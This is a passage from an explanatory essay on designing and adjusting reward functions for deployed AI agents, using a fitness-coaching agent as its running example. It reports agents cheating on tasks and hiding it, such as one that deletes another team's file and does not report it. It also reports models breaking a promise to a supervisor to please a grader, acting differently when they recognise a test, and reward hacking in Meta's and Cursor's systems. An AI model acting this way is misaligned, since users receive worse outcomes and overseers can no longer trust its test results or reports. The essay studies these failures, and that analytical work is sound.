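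A simulated customer also never receives the product, so the choice between two pitches is closer to human prejudgement than to a grounded signal. A reward that subtracted returns and complaints would penalize the invented claim about silicone, but only after some customers had bought the product. Real voters are in a worse position because they may never find out that a campaign statement was false. These experiments may therefore overstate the danger for signals that include later consequences, but not for raw sales, votes or likes, which are recorded before people can check the claims.

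### How often current agents cheat

El and Zou's models are small and old by late-2026 standards. For current agents, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI safety testing company, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

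| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Four models with openly available weights fell between 16.6% and 44.1%. The figures are imprecise. Gray Swan's confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order near the top may not mean much. But the gap between 1% and 60% is far too large to be sampling error, and it also appears between models from the same company. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

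Training probably accounts for much of it. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models that share a design and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, which then learned mainly from examples, cheated in 0.6% of runs, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which then learned by reinforcement, cheated in 13.9%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so this is strong evidence of a link but doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

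In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) compared an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a single run of reinforcement learning that aimed only at capability, without safety training. They trained copies of each version further on invented documents, which taught some copies that the grader, the program that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task, and taught others that it rewards honesty. In a test where the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor, the late version broke it 87% of the time when taught that the grader rewards finishing and 9% when taught that it rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. More training had made the model's honesty depend more on what it believed would score well.

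Low cheating rates are harder to interpret when a model cares about its score, because it will behave well wherever it expects the grader to reward good behavior. A published safety test is an obvious place to expect that. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, recognized their setup as a test and followed the user's preference instead of the grader's.

Cheating also depends on the task and its environment. Some models in Thaman's benchmark that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, perhaps because honest solutions were harder to find. Closing obvious loopholes cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, without lowering the success rate. In one task, o3 copied the answers from a file meant for the grader. When Thaman removed access to that file, o3 solved the task honestly.

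Instructions can reduce cheating, but they don't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0% with no warning to 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden behavior and threatened automatic failure, but four models cheated more under stricter instructions.

Agents can also pick up cheating from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% cheated if the teammate's work had been accepted. Most copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". A company that ran one fitness agent per user and let the agents share successful messages could spread a cheat the same way.

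Finally, the measured cheating rate depends on how evaluators define and detect cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it breaks an explicit rule or goes outside the scope of the task. It uses a language model to search the records of each run, and treats its figures as lower bounds because the model can miss cases.

So a designer shouldn't assume that a model with a 0.8% cheating rate on Gray Swan's tasks will cheat in 0.8% of conversations about exercise. The tracker is useful for ruling out a model that cheats half the time, but the designer still has to test the chosen model with the reward, tools and instructions it will have.

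### Raising the pressure in steps

The test needs a way to vary how strongly the agent optimizes. One simple way is to have the fitness agent draft several messages and send the one it predicts will earn the highest reward. Selection increases with the number of drafts, from none with one draft to a lot with 64. The designer could also vary the amount of training or the range of actions the agent may take, but should change only one factor at a time.

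The test also needs a measure of the goal that the reward doesn't use, such as the monthly timed stair climb. At each level of pressure, the designer compares users who have the agent with a control group, as the Google trial did. A single user's times will be too noisy for this. If changes in climbing time have a standard deviation of six seconds, the designer needs about 140 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a two-second difference.

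Suppose that with one draft, users walk 100 more steps a day than the control group and climb the stairs one second faster. With four drafts, they gain 250 steps and three seconds. With 16, they gain 450 steps and still three seconds, and with 64, they gain 900 steps but climb one second slower than the control group. The designer should stop at four, because going to 16 adds 200 steps without improving the stair climb. Those extra steps may have come from users shaking their wrists or pacing at midnight, and somebody should read the messages to find out. Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold would be crossed only at 64 drafts.

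Researchers have drawn similar curves for chatbots. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, cites a 2023 result that relates true reward to KL divergence, a measure of how far training has moved a model's outputs from where they started. The models in that work are long out of date, and it used another AI model's score in place of the true reward, so its numbers can't be relied on for a fitness agent. But a designer can still use the method by tracking how far the agent has moved from its original behavior and checking the stair climb more often as that distance grows.

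Stopping early means accepting a weaker agent than the technology allows. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that discuss limiting optimization to protect against badly specified goals. The steps should get smaller as the pressure rises, because losses can grow faster, as they did with the last unit of recovery. The designer should repeat the test after any change to the model, the reward or the agent's tools.

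The stair climb also becomes less reliable when designers optimize for its results. Using it to choose among four levels of pressure does little harm, but if a designer used it to choose among 500 reward functions, the winner's good result would be partly luck. An agent that hurts people quickly, or in some way the climb doesn't measure, could also pass every level.

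## Building the reward function and the loop that adjusts it

After choosing the signals and testing how hard an agent can push them, a designer still has to combine them into a single number. This means deciding, for example, how many steps are worth an hour of sleep, and the first answer will probably be wrong. In Silver and Sutton's sketch, users' ratings correct it. The sketch contains no equations, but the problem has a standard mathematical form, and researchers have worked on versions of it since at least 2009.

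### The two loops as equations

The simplest reward is a weighted sum. If g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the fitness agent's scores for steps, sleep and recovery on day t, the reward for that day is

r(t) = w₁g₁(t) + w₂g₂(t) + w₃g₃(t)

The outer loop can change the weights w. In Silver and Sutton's neural network, w would stand for all the adjustable numbers.

The inner loop looks for the policy π(w) with the largest expected value of

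r(0) + γr(1) + γ²r(2) + …

The discount factor γ is a number slightly below one that makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. If γ is 0.99 per day, a reward two months away counts about 55% as much as the same reward today. If γ is 0.9, it counts less than 0.2% as much, and the agent would have almost no reason to work on resting heart rate.

The outer loop looks for the weights w with the largest value of

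U(π(w))

where U is users' average satisfaction with the agent's behavior. Users never see the weights, which affect them only through what the agent does. To find out how good a set of weights is, a designer has to train an agent on them and let people live with it for a while.

The earlier example of a user with ten units of weekly effort shows how the weights affect the agent's behavior. Suppose the agent maximizes a weighted sum of the square roots of the effort spent on steps, sleep and recovery. In an area with weight w that already gets x units, extra effort adds reward at a rate of w/(2√x). The total is highest when this rate is the same in every area, so √x must be proportional to w, and x to w². If the designer doubles the weight on sleep, the ratio of effort on sleep to effort on steps quadruples.

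### Where the idea comes from

Silver and Sutton cite *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Chentanez, Barto and Singh, 2004) for the idea of a reward built inside the agent. The paper describes an agent in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell and a toy monkey. The agent earned an extra reward whenever a light or sound changed in a way it had not predicted. As its predictions improved, that reward shrank, and the agent moved on to something harder. Chentanez, Barto and Singh wrote the rule for the extra reward by hand and nothing adjusted it later, so the paper is a source only for the inner loop.

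Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, added the outer problem of choosing the reward. They distinguish between the reward an agent learns from and a score that someone else uses to judge the agent's whole life. The optimal reward is the one that leads the agent to the highest average score across a range of environments. Silver and Sutton's outer loop has the same form, with user satisfaction as the score.

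The best reward function can look quite different from the score it is meant to raise. In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, a simulated animal lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. It scored a point for every step it was not hungry and nothing for drinking, but it could not eat while thirsty. They tested 3,240 reward functions, each for a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The best one gave the animal 0.04 less reward for being hungry and thirsty than for being hungry alone, although the score ignored thirst. The size of this penalty mattered a lot, because some reward functions made not being thirsty so attractive that the animal drank often and ate too little.

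Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a well-designed internal reward helps because real agents are limited. An agent that could work everything out for itself would not need the hint about water. If satisfaction is a fitness agent's overall objective, as Silver and Sutton's footnote allows, heart rate and sleep serve the same purpose as that hint. The outer loop would then keep them as long as they raised ratings, whether or not they still measured health.

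### One update, step by step

Suppose the watch can now measure recovery, and the designer starts with weights of 1 on steps, 1 on sleep and 0.5 on recovery. The trained agent gives 4.44 of the user's ten units to steps, 4.44 to sleep and 1.11 to recovery. The true benefit, which counts all three areas equally, is 5.27 out of a possible 5.48. Assume for now that users' ratings match the true benefit.

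After the agent has acted and users have rated it, the designer has to estimate how the ratings would change with each weight. The designer can do this directly by training three more agents, each with a different weight raised by 0.1, and giving each to a different group of users.

| Weight raised by 0.1 | New split (steps, sleep, recovery) | Change in benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 4.92, 4.07, 1.02 | −0.03 |
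| Sleep | 4.07, 4.92, 1.02 | −0.03 |
| Recovery | 4.24, 4.24, 1.53 | +0.08 |

The designer then moves each weight in the direction that helps, moving it further if its effect is larger. A reasonable step would raise the weight on recovery to 0.91 and lower the other two to 0.86. The agent retrained with these weights splits its effort into about 3.2, 3.2 and 3.6. With perfect information, this single update brings the benefit within 0.01 of the maximum.

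Real ratings are much less informative. If each user's rating equals the true benefit plus a random error with a standard deviation of one, the designer needs about 2,400 users per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect of the recovery weight, and about 19,500 for the steps weight. Varying several weights at once reduces the number of users needed, because each person's rating then counts toward every estimate. But a neural network can have millions of adjustable numbers, too many to test this way. Each group also has to use its agent long enough to form an opinion of it.

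Testing a small change to a weight can also miss its effect completely. In the late-walk example, the agent lets the user sleep only once an hour of sleep earns more than about 5.33 points. A designer who raised the weight on sleep from 4.0 to 4.1 would see no change in behavior or ratings, and might conclude that sleep doesn't matter to users. Raising it from 5.3 to 5.4 would end the late walks.

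The last step is to retrain the agent on the new reward, though sometimes a quicker fix is available. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes to a model's weights, which are slower but more stable, from changes to its instructions, memory and tools, which are faster and easier to reverse. A designer could stop late messages the same afternoon with an instruction, then retrain the agent over the following weeks. The new reward still matters, because an agent that keeps learning from the old one would keep looking for other ways to get the user walking at night.

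### Cheaper estimates

Instead of training several agents and comparing them, a designer can sometimes use calculus to work out how a change in the reward would have altered the agent's last training step. Researchers call this a meta-gradient. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, used it for agents that play Atari video games. The agent learned from the game's points plus a bonus, and the bonus had adjustable parameters η. One training step moves the policy's parameters from θ to θ′ by a formula that includes the bonus, so the chain rule gives

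effect of η on points = (effect of θ′ on points) × (effect of η on θ′)

Roughly, when an action tends to come before a high score, the update raises the bonus for that action.

Measuring the effect of θ′ on points would normally require a new game with the updated policy. Zheng and colleagues instead reused the old game, giving more weight to actions that the updated policy would take more often. This would be very useful for a fitness agent, which would otherwise need another week of data from the user, but it is reliable only while the updated policy stays close to the old one.

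Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 15 games, and it improved scores on most of them. They tried 24 combinations of settings for the learned bonus and plotted the best, so some of the gain may have come from tuning.

The calculation needs a formula that connects the reward to the agent's behavior. *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2024) notes that most work of this kind is limited to parts of training where such a formula exists. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) loosens the requirement with an update that uses only records of what the agent did. Atari games award points as the agent plays, but a weekly rating covers dozens of messages, and no formula connects the messages to the rating. A designer would have to train another model to predict ratings, and the outer loop would then maximize the predicted ratings, even where they are wrong.

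Evolutionary search needs no such formula. It tries many reward functions, keeps the better ones, and makes new candidates by altering and combining them. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* used this approach to find rewards that helped agents learn faster than the task's natural reward did. The search still has to train an agent for every candidate. A language model can reduce the number of candidates by reading the results so far and writing a better reward function.

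### Errors that no weight can fix

All these methods can only choose rewards built from the available signals. Suppose the watch can't measure recovery. The reward then has weights only on steps and sleep, and the agent gives recovery nothing. Weights of 2 and 1 lead to a split of 8, 2, 0 and a benefit of 4.24. Equal weights lead to a split of 5, 5, 0 and a benefit of 4.47, the highest that any pair of weights can produce, so the outer loop would settle there. Yet this user had a benefit of 5.38 before installing the app, with a split of 2, 3, 5.

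An outer loop can therefore converge perfectly and still leave the user worse off than before it started. This is a small case of the theorem about incomplete rewards, and better estimates of the weights would not help. If ratings stay low and no change to the weights improves them, the designer has good reason to look for a missing signal.

Caps on the reward can limit the damage. If the agent earned no extra reward for putting more than three units into steps or more than three into sleep, it would have no reason to take the remaining four from recovery. It would have no reason to protect recovery either, but the user might rest if the agent left them alone.

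Silver and Sutton's reward network offers another solution, because its input includes the agent's conversations with the user. If users write that their legs ache, the network could learn to lower the reward after such messages. This helps only with problems that users notice and mention, and it also gives the agent a reason to discourage complaints.

### Three systems that adjust rewards automatically

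*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes DERL, a system that trains a small language model to write reward formulas. *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent together with a second model that judges the agent's steps. *EAU* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets a coding agent edit the whole training setup during training.

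| System | What the outer loop tries to raise | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DERL | Share of test tasks completed | 65.0% on unfamiliar household tasks | 29.7% with a reward for completion only |
| RLAnything | Agreement with task outcomes and among the judge's own verdicts | 55.6% on familiar household tasks | 51.1% with a fixed judge |
| EAU | Task success with simulated users | 60.0% on programming tasks | 43.9% for the best earlier method |

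The household tasks come from ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent finds and moves objects. The three systems used different models, so the rows are not comparable.

DERL comes closest to the equations above. Its formulas combine four ready-made signals. In ALFWorld, one signal records whether the agent completed the task, and the others score its actions in the first, middle and last third of the attempt. In each round the language model writes eight formulas, and a separate copy of the agent trains on each. Each formula's score is the share of held-out tasks that its copy completes. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to write formulas like the ones that scored well. A full search took between 5 and 16 rounds, or 40 to 128 training runs.

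Learning to write formulas helped, though the gain was modest for 56 training runs. On a set of school mathematics problems, DERL's best formula led to 79.2% correct answers, compared with 75.8% for a reward that counted only correct answers. With the same number of training runs, randomly sampled formulas reached 76.5%, and formulas from GPT-4o, which was given earlier scores but not trained on them, reached 77.2%.

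Cheng and colleagues also reversed one of the mathematics signals so that it penalized correct formatting. DERL gave that signal a negative weight, and accuracy was still 77.8%. An outer loop should be able to repair this sort of mistake. Removing a signal lowered accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points, but the researchers never removed the signal for a correct answer, so their test provides little evidence about a case like the missing recovery signal.

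DERL's early formulas would be a serious problem with real users. Of the first eight formulas in one ALFWorld run, two would not execute, and two more produced agents that completed 0% and 2.3% of the held-out tasks. By the fourth round the average had risen from 44% to 87%, while the best result had risen only from 89.5% to 89.8%, so most of the progress came from producing fewer bad formulas. A bad formula in a text game wastes computing time, but a fitness company would be testing it on a group of customers. At four weeks per round, 5 to 16 rounds would also take 20 to 64 weeks.

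In RLAnything, the judge is a language model that rates each of the agent's steps three times, giving +1 for a good step and −1 for a bad one. The agent's reward for a step is the average rating plus the final outcome, which is +1 for success and −1 for failure. The judge's reward for each rating is that rating multiplied by the agent's reward for the step. For example, if the agent succeeds and the ratings for a step are +1, +1 and −1, the agent's reward is 1 + ⅓, or about 1.33. The judge then receives about 1.33 for each positive rating and −1.33 for the negative one, so training makes it rate such steps more favorably.

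Training compares the three votes on a step with one another, so the judge learns nothing from a step when all three agree, even if they are all wrong. Wang and colleagues also prove that the judge's training becomes lopsided when the agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, so they make tasks harder or easier to compensate. A fitness company whose users nearly all give five stars would have a similar problem, but it couldn't get more varied ratings by making things harder for its users.

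On familiar ALFWorld tasks, reinforcement learning with a fixed judge raised the agent's success rate from 39.0% to 51.1%. Training the judge as well brought a smaller gain, to 55.6%, and adjusting the difficulty of the tasks raised the rate to 60.2%. The trained judge's verdicts matched a stronger model's on only 56.4% of steps. A reward can evidently be wrong quite often and still be useful for training, at least when it also includes the true outcome.

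EAU looks the most like a product with users, since its agent has to ask a person questions to find out what they want, though that person is played by a language model or a set of fixed rules. At regular intervals, the coding agent (Claude Opus 5 in the main experiments) reads the training records and can change the simulated user, the reward or the training settings. The programming result is impressive, but it provides little evidence about adjusting rewards, because the coding agent left the reward settings alone in the two full programming runs that Cai and colleagues analyze. It did find and repair a faulty counter that had been blocking 41% of the conversations.

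The record of those runs shows what an outer loop is like in practice. The coding agent made 15 changes to the settings. Two did measurable harm, and three times the coding agent credited a change with an effect but later withdrew the claim. After one change, the simulated user volunteered information more often. Success rose on one measure, but the agent being trained asked questions in 26% of its turns instead of 40%. A loop based only on the success measure would have kept the change, but the coding agent reversed it because the training was supposed to teach the skill of asking questions.

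None of the three systems used ratings from real people. A program can check thousands of household tasks overnight, and the agent can't use flattery to get a better score from it. These systems are therefore good evidence that an automatic loop can improve a reward when the target is easy to measure and hard for the agent to influence. User satisfaction is harder to measure and easier to influence.

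### Why the outer loop has to be slower

Ratings are useful only if the designer knows which reward produced the behavior that users are rating. After a change to the weights, the agent needs time to learn, and users need time to notice. If both take two weeks, a complaint in the first week is probably about behavior that the old reward produced, and a designer who responds by changing the weights again corrects the same mistake twice.

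Researchers handle the agent's part of this delay in different ways. Zheng and colleagues changed the reward after every training step, which can work when points arrive constantly. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) lets the agent take a fixed number of training steps between changes to the reward. DERL changes the reward only after a whole training run. Waiting longer gives a cleaner measurement but leaves a bad reward in place for longer.

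A simple rule shows what happens when feedback comes late. Let the error be the distance between the current weight on recovery and the best one. Each week, the designer corrects a fraction k of the error that users reported, but the reports describe the situation d weeks ago:

next error = current error − k × (error d weeks ago)

With no delay, the error shrinks as long as k is between 0 and 2. If k is above 1, each correction overshoots, but by less each time. With a delay of d, the upper limit on k is 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)), with the angle in radians, which falls as d grows. At that limit, the error swings back and forth without growing or shrinking. k has to be smaller still to avoid overshooting altogether.

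| Delay in weeks | Error dies out if k is below | No overshoot if k is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.067 |
| 12 | 0.13 | 0.029 |

Correcting half of the reported error each week is cautious when there is no delay, since the error goes from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. With a delay of five weeks, the error reaches zero in the second week, but the designer keeps correcting because the complaints arriving then are still about the original problem. By the seventh week the error is −2.25, more than twice as large as at the start and in the opposite direction. By the seventeenth it is 4.6. Users would get far too little rest, then far too much, then too little again, even though each correction was a sensible response to their reports.

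At k = 0.067 the error never overshoots, but it takes about eight weeks to halve. The designer has to choose between a loop that might oscillate and one that leaves people with a bad reward for months, and some harms need to be corrected sooner. Resting heart rate can take two months to respond, so even a small correction may be too large.

This rule is hard to apply in practice because the designer doesn't know k, which depends on how strongly behavior responds to the weights and how strongly ratings respond to behavior. Near a switching point, such as the one at 5.33 points for an hour of sleep, a tiny correction changes the behavior all at once. The delay can also be longer than expected. One change in EAU took more than ten training steps to show its effect, longer than the coding agent waited before checking. A designer should start with small corrections and wait for ratings of the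 new behavior before making another. If successive corrections to the same weight keep changing direction, they are probably too large.

### Learning from users the agent has already changed

Even if the loop is slow and feedback is prompt, the feedback comes from people whom the agent has influenced. Suppose the designer retrains the reward every month to match the amount of exercise users say they prefer, which depends partly on what they are used to. If they prefer 2 hours a week plus half of what they do now, an agent that starts them at 2 hours will move them to 3, then 3.5, then 3.75, and level off at 4. If they prefer 2 hours plus 1.1 times what they do now, it will move them to 4.2, then 6.6, then 9.3, and keep going up. In both cases, the reward fits the latest data perfectly every month.

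Juan Perdomo and colleagues, who named this problem performative prediction in 2020, proved that repeated retraining settles if people's responses shift only slightly when the model changes, given some conditions on how the model's errors are measured. But the point where it settles may not be the best one. At four hours a week, each new round of data will show that users want four hours, even if three would be better for their knees.

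The agent also affects who is left to give ratings. Suppose 60 users like its early-morning messages and rate it 4, while 40 dislike them and rate it 2. The average is 3.2. If half of the unhappy users delete the app, the average rises to 3.5 even though the agent hasn't improved, and the next version of the reward will favor early messages more strongly. This can happen even if the agent doesn't try to steer its own reward.

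One remedy is to keep a small group of users on randomly varied settings, within hard safety limits, and to count everyone who leaves. The group's answers show how people respond to exercise plans that the current agent would never suggest. However, some users get a plan the designer expects to be slightly worse.

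## Collecting feedback from users of a running product

The outer loop depends on data about user satisfaction, but most users never say whether they are satisfied. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) reports that 372 programmers at Google sent about 36,000 messages to an internal coding assistant over nine weeks in 2025. They clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on about 200 of the replies, or 0.6%. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot reacted with a heart emoji to about 0.1% of its messages.

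A company can get more feedback by reading what users write next, checking whether they keep the agent's work, and counting how many come back. These methods cover more people, but each has its own bias, and some take weeks.

### Ratings and the people who give them

Suppose an agent does well in 800 of 1,000 conversations and badly in the other 200. If 1% of the satisfied users click thumbs up and 10% of the dissatisfied ones click thumbs down, the company gets 8 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down, an approval rate of 29%. An agent that did well in only 286 conversations would get the same clicks if 2.8% of both satisfied and dissatisfied users responded, so the company can't tell the two agents apart from the ratings alone.

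Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system whose user ratings implied 34% quality, when the true figure was an estimated 83%. They propose sorting conversations by topic and weighting each topic by its share of all conversations. In simulations, this worked only when they also gave the method a rough estimate of how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. Its estimates were then within 4 to 13 percentage points of the truth, while the raw average was off by 25 to 43. A company could estimate these response rates by surveying a random sample of users.

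Ratings can also be too favorable. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users gave those conversations a thumbs up more often than average.

### Complaints in the next message

Nam and colleagues used a language model to label the tone of users' follow-up messages. About 7% of all messages were negative and 1% were positive, together giving 13 times as much feedback as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The labels matched human judgment 75% of the time. Praise is rare partly because satisfied users often leave without replying. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in 1.25% of user messages.

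Many dissatisfied users don't complain in words either. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) studied 824 messages to ChatGPT from users who had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. The best detectors of dissatisfaction reached an average precision of about 33%, compared with 17.8% for guessing. One user asked for an Instagram bio and then wrote only "SHORTER", which is easier to recognize as a complaint when compared with the user's earlier, longer message. The dataset is small, but a company that reads only the user's next message after a reply will probably miss a lot of dissatisfaction.

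Researchers disagree about how useful the complaints are. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) calls them a noisy signal for training. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise faulty replies with and without the user's complaint. On real conversations, a large model fixed 89% of the faults with the complaint and 70% without it, while a small model fixed 53% with it and 26% without it. An AI judge decided what counted as fixed, but it agreed poorly with human checkers on these conversations. It agreed well with people on replies that the researchers had broken on purpose, so those results are better evidence. On those replies, the complaint raised the small model's success rate from 42.7% to 77.9%.

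Only about half of the real complaints applied to everyone asking the same question. Others were personal, such as one from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and then wanted it to be vegan. If a designer trained one shared reward on every complaint, the agent would learn to give vegan recipes to everyone who asked for pasta.

Complaints can also train a model directly. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, gave a model the user's next message and measured how that changed the probability of each word in the original reply. Their method penalized words that became less likely and rewarded words that became more likely. Training on 14,000 real conversations raised one small model's score on an instruction-following test from 83.9% to 85.0%. Most other scores also rose slightly, though a smaller model got worse at hard programming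 and mathematics questions.

### Kept work and returning users

A coding assistant can get feedback on nearly every suggestion, without asking users, by recording whether they keep it. But people accept short, easy suggestions more readily, and GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes how maximizing the acceptance rate of its assistant Copilot could favor large numbers of such suggestions. GitHub therefore also began to measure how many accepted characters stayed in the code. An early version trained by reinforcement learning then made its suggestions longer by padding them with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

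A company can also raise the acceptance rate by making fewer suggestions. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its autocomplete model on the suggestions that users accepted and rejected. Cursor reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. That gives only about 1% more accepted suggestions for the same amount of use (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the users' main gain was fewer interruptions.

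A company has to wait to see whether users return, and the result doesn't show why they did or didn't. At Google, programmers whose messages were more positive over four weeks were more likely to use the assistant in the next four, but the correlation was only 0.15. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes live tests at Meta that track both how many people use a chatbot and how much the active ones use it. An update that drives away light users can raise average use among active users, because only heavy users remain in the average.

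| Channel | In the fitness agent | How common | How late | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from one to five | 0.6% of replies at Google | Up to a week | Strong feelings |
| Reaction | A heart on a message | 0.1% of messages at Meta | Seconds | Friendly tone |
| Next message | "My knee hurts" | 8% of messages at Google | Minutes to days | Complaints outnumber praise |
| Kept work | The user does the planned run | Nearly every suggestion | Hours to days | Easy suggestions |
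| Return | The user still has the app next month | Every user | Weeks | Habit, lack of alternatives |

### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, easy to interpret and linked to long-term satisfaction. They examined how hearts, thumbs up and thumbs down on new users' first day related to whether those users were still active 8 to 14 days later. When the share of first-day replies with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for how much each person had used the chatbot on the first day. But people who enjoy chatbots may both give hearts and come back, so the analysis doesn't show that earning more hearts makes anyone stay.

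The researchers then trained a language model to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They used a million examples, sampled so that a tenth had hearts. A reply without a heart counted as a zero, whether the user disliked it or never thought of reacting. On new conversations, the predictor ranked a reply with a heart above one without about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. However, it was poor at telling true replies from false ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals.

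Next, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a larger model. In every version, the reward weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, both scored by models trained on expert annotations. The weight on predicted hearts varied by version and was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The model wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the best one, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

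| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Unsafe replies in tests | Wrongful refusals in tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

Since hearts are so rare, a 28% increase means about 280 more per million replies. The 9.7% increase means about 97 more, with a confidence interval from 7 to 187. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

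Helpfulness fell each time the weight on hearts rose, and both versions of the chatbot trained for hearts gave more unsafe replies than the version that wasn't. These results don't fully support Han and colleagues' statement that the chatbot maintained its helpfulness and safety.

The training also produced a clear case of reward hacking. People often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Both versions trained for hearts said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the higher weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. The researchers found the problem by reading replies, since they couldn't detect it from the rising heart count. They limited it by choosing a lower weight. They also suggested rewarding hearts only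 when a reply is helpful, but didn't test that.

Meta's work only partly tests Silver and Sutton's design, in which feedback adjusts a reward made from measured results. Meta put predicted feedback directly into the reward, and no part of that reward measured whether the chatbot's advice had worked.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor's coding model, Composer, edits files and runs commands for its users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., March 2026) describes how Cursor trains the model by recording users' responses to the current version in its editor and turning them into rewards. Part of the reward depends on the edits Composer makes, though Cursor hasn't published the full formula. After adjusting the model, Cursor tests it and releases it if it hasn't become noticeably worse. A cycle takes about five hours. The speed matters because feedback on an old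 version is less useful for training a model that has since changed.

In a live comparison, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The company reported these figures itself, without sample sizes or margins of error. Response delays also fell by 10.3%, and faster replies alone may have pleased users.

Composer learned two ways to exploit its reward. The first arose because the training data originally left out any example in which Composer sent an invalid command to a tool, such as the one that reads files. Composer learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, since this avoided a penalty. Engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. A fitness reward that skips days without watch data has the same weakness.

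Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Staff noticed through monitoring that it was making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but real users want their work done and will object, so each cheat becomes something like a bug report. Real use also removes one opportunity for cheating. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says models sometimes recognize a simulated environment and try tricks there.

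This argument is convincing for failures that users notice and dislike. A programmer whose code won't run usually finds out quickly. But Cursor caught the needless questions through its own monitoring, and Meta's users gave the most hearts to the version that said goodbye too often. The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, which is in doubt when a model is cheating. In a simulation, engineers can look for the fault without anyone getting hurt. In a running product, a fitness agent that kept asking about the user's schedule to avoid giving difficult advice might seem attentive for months.

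### The staff in the outer loop

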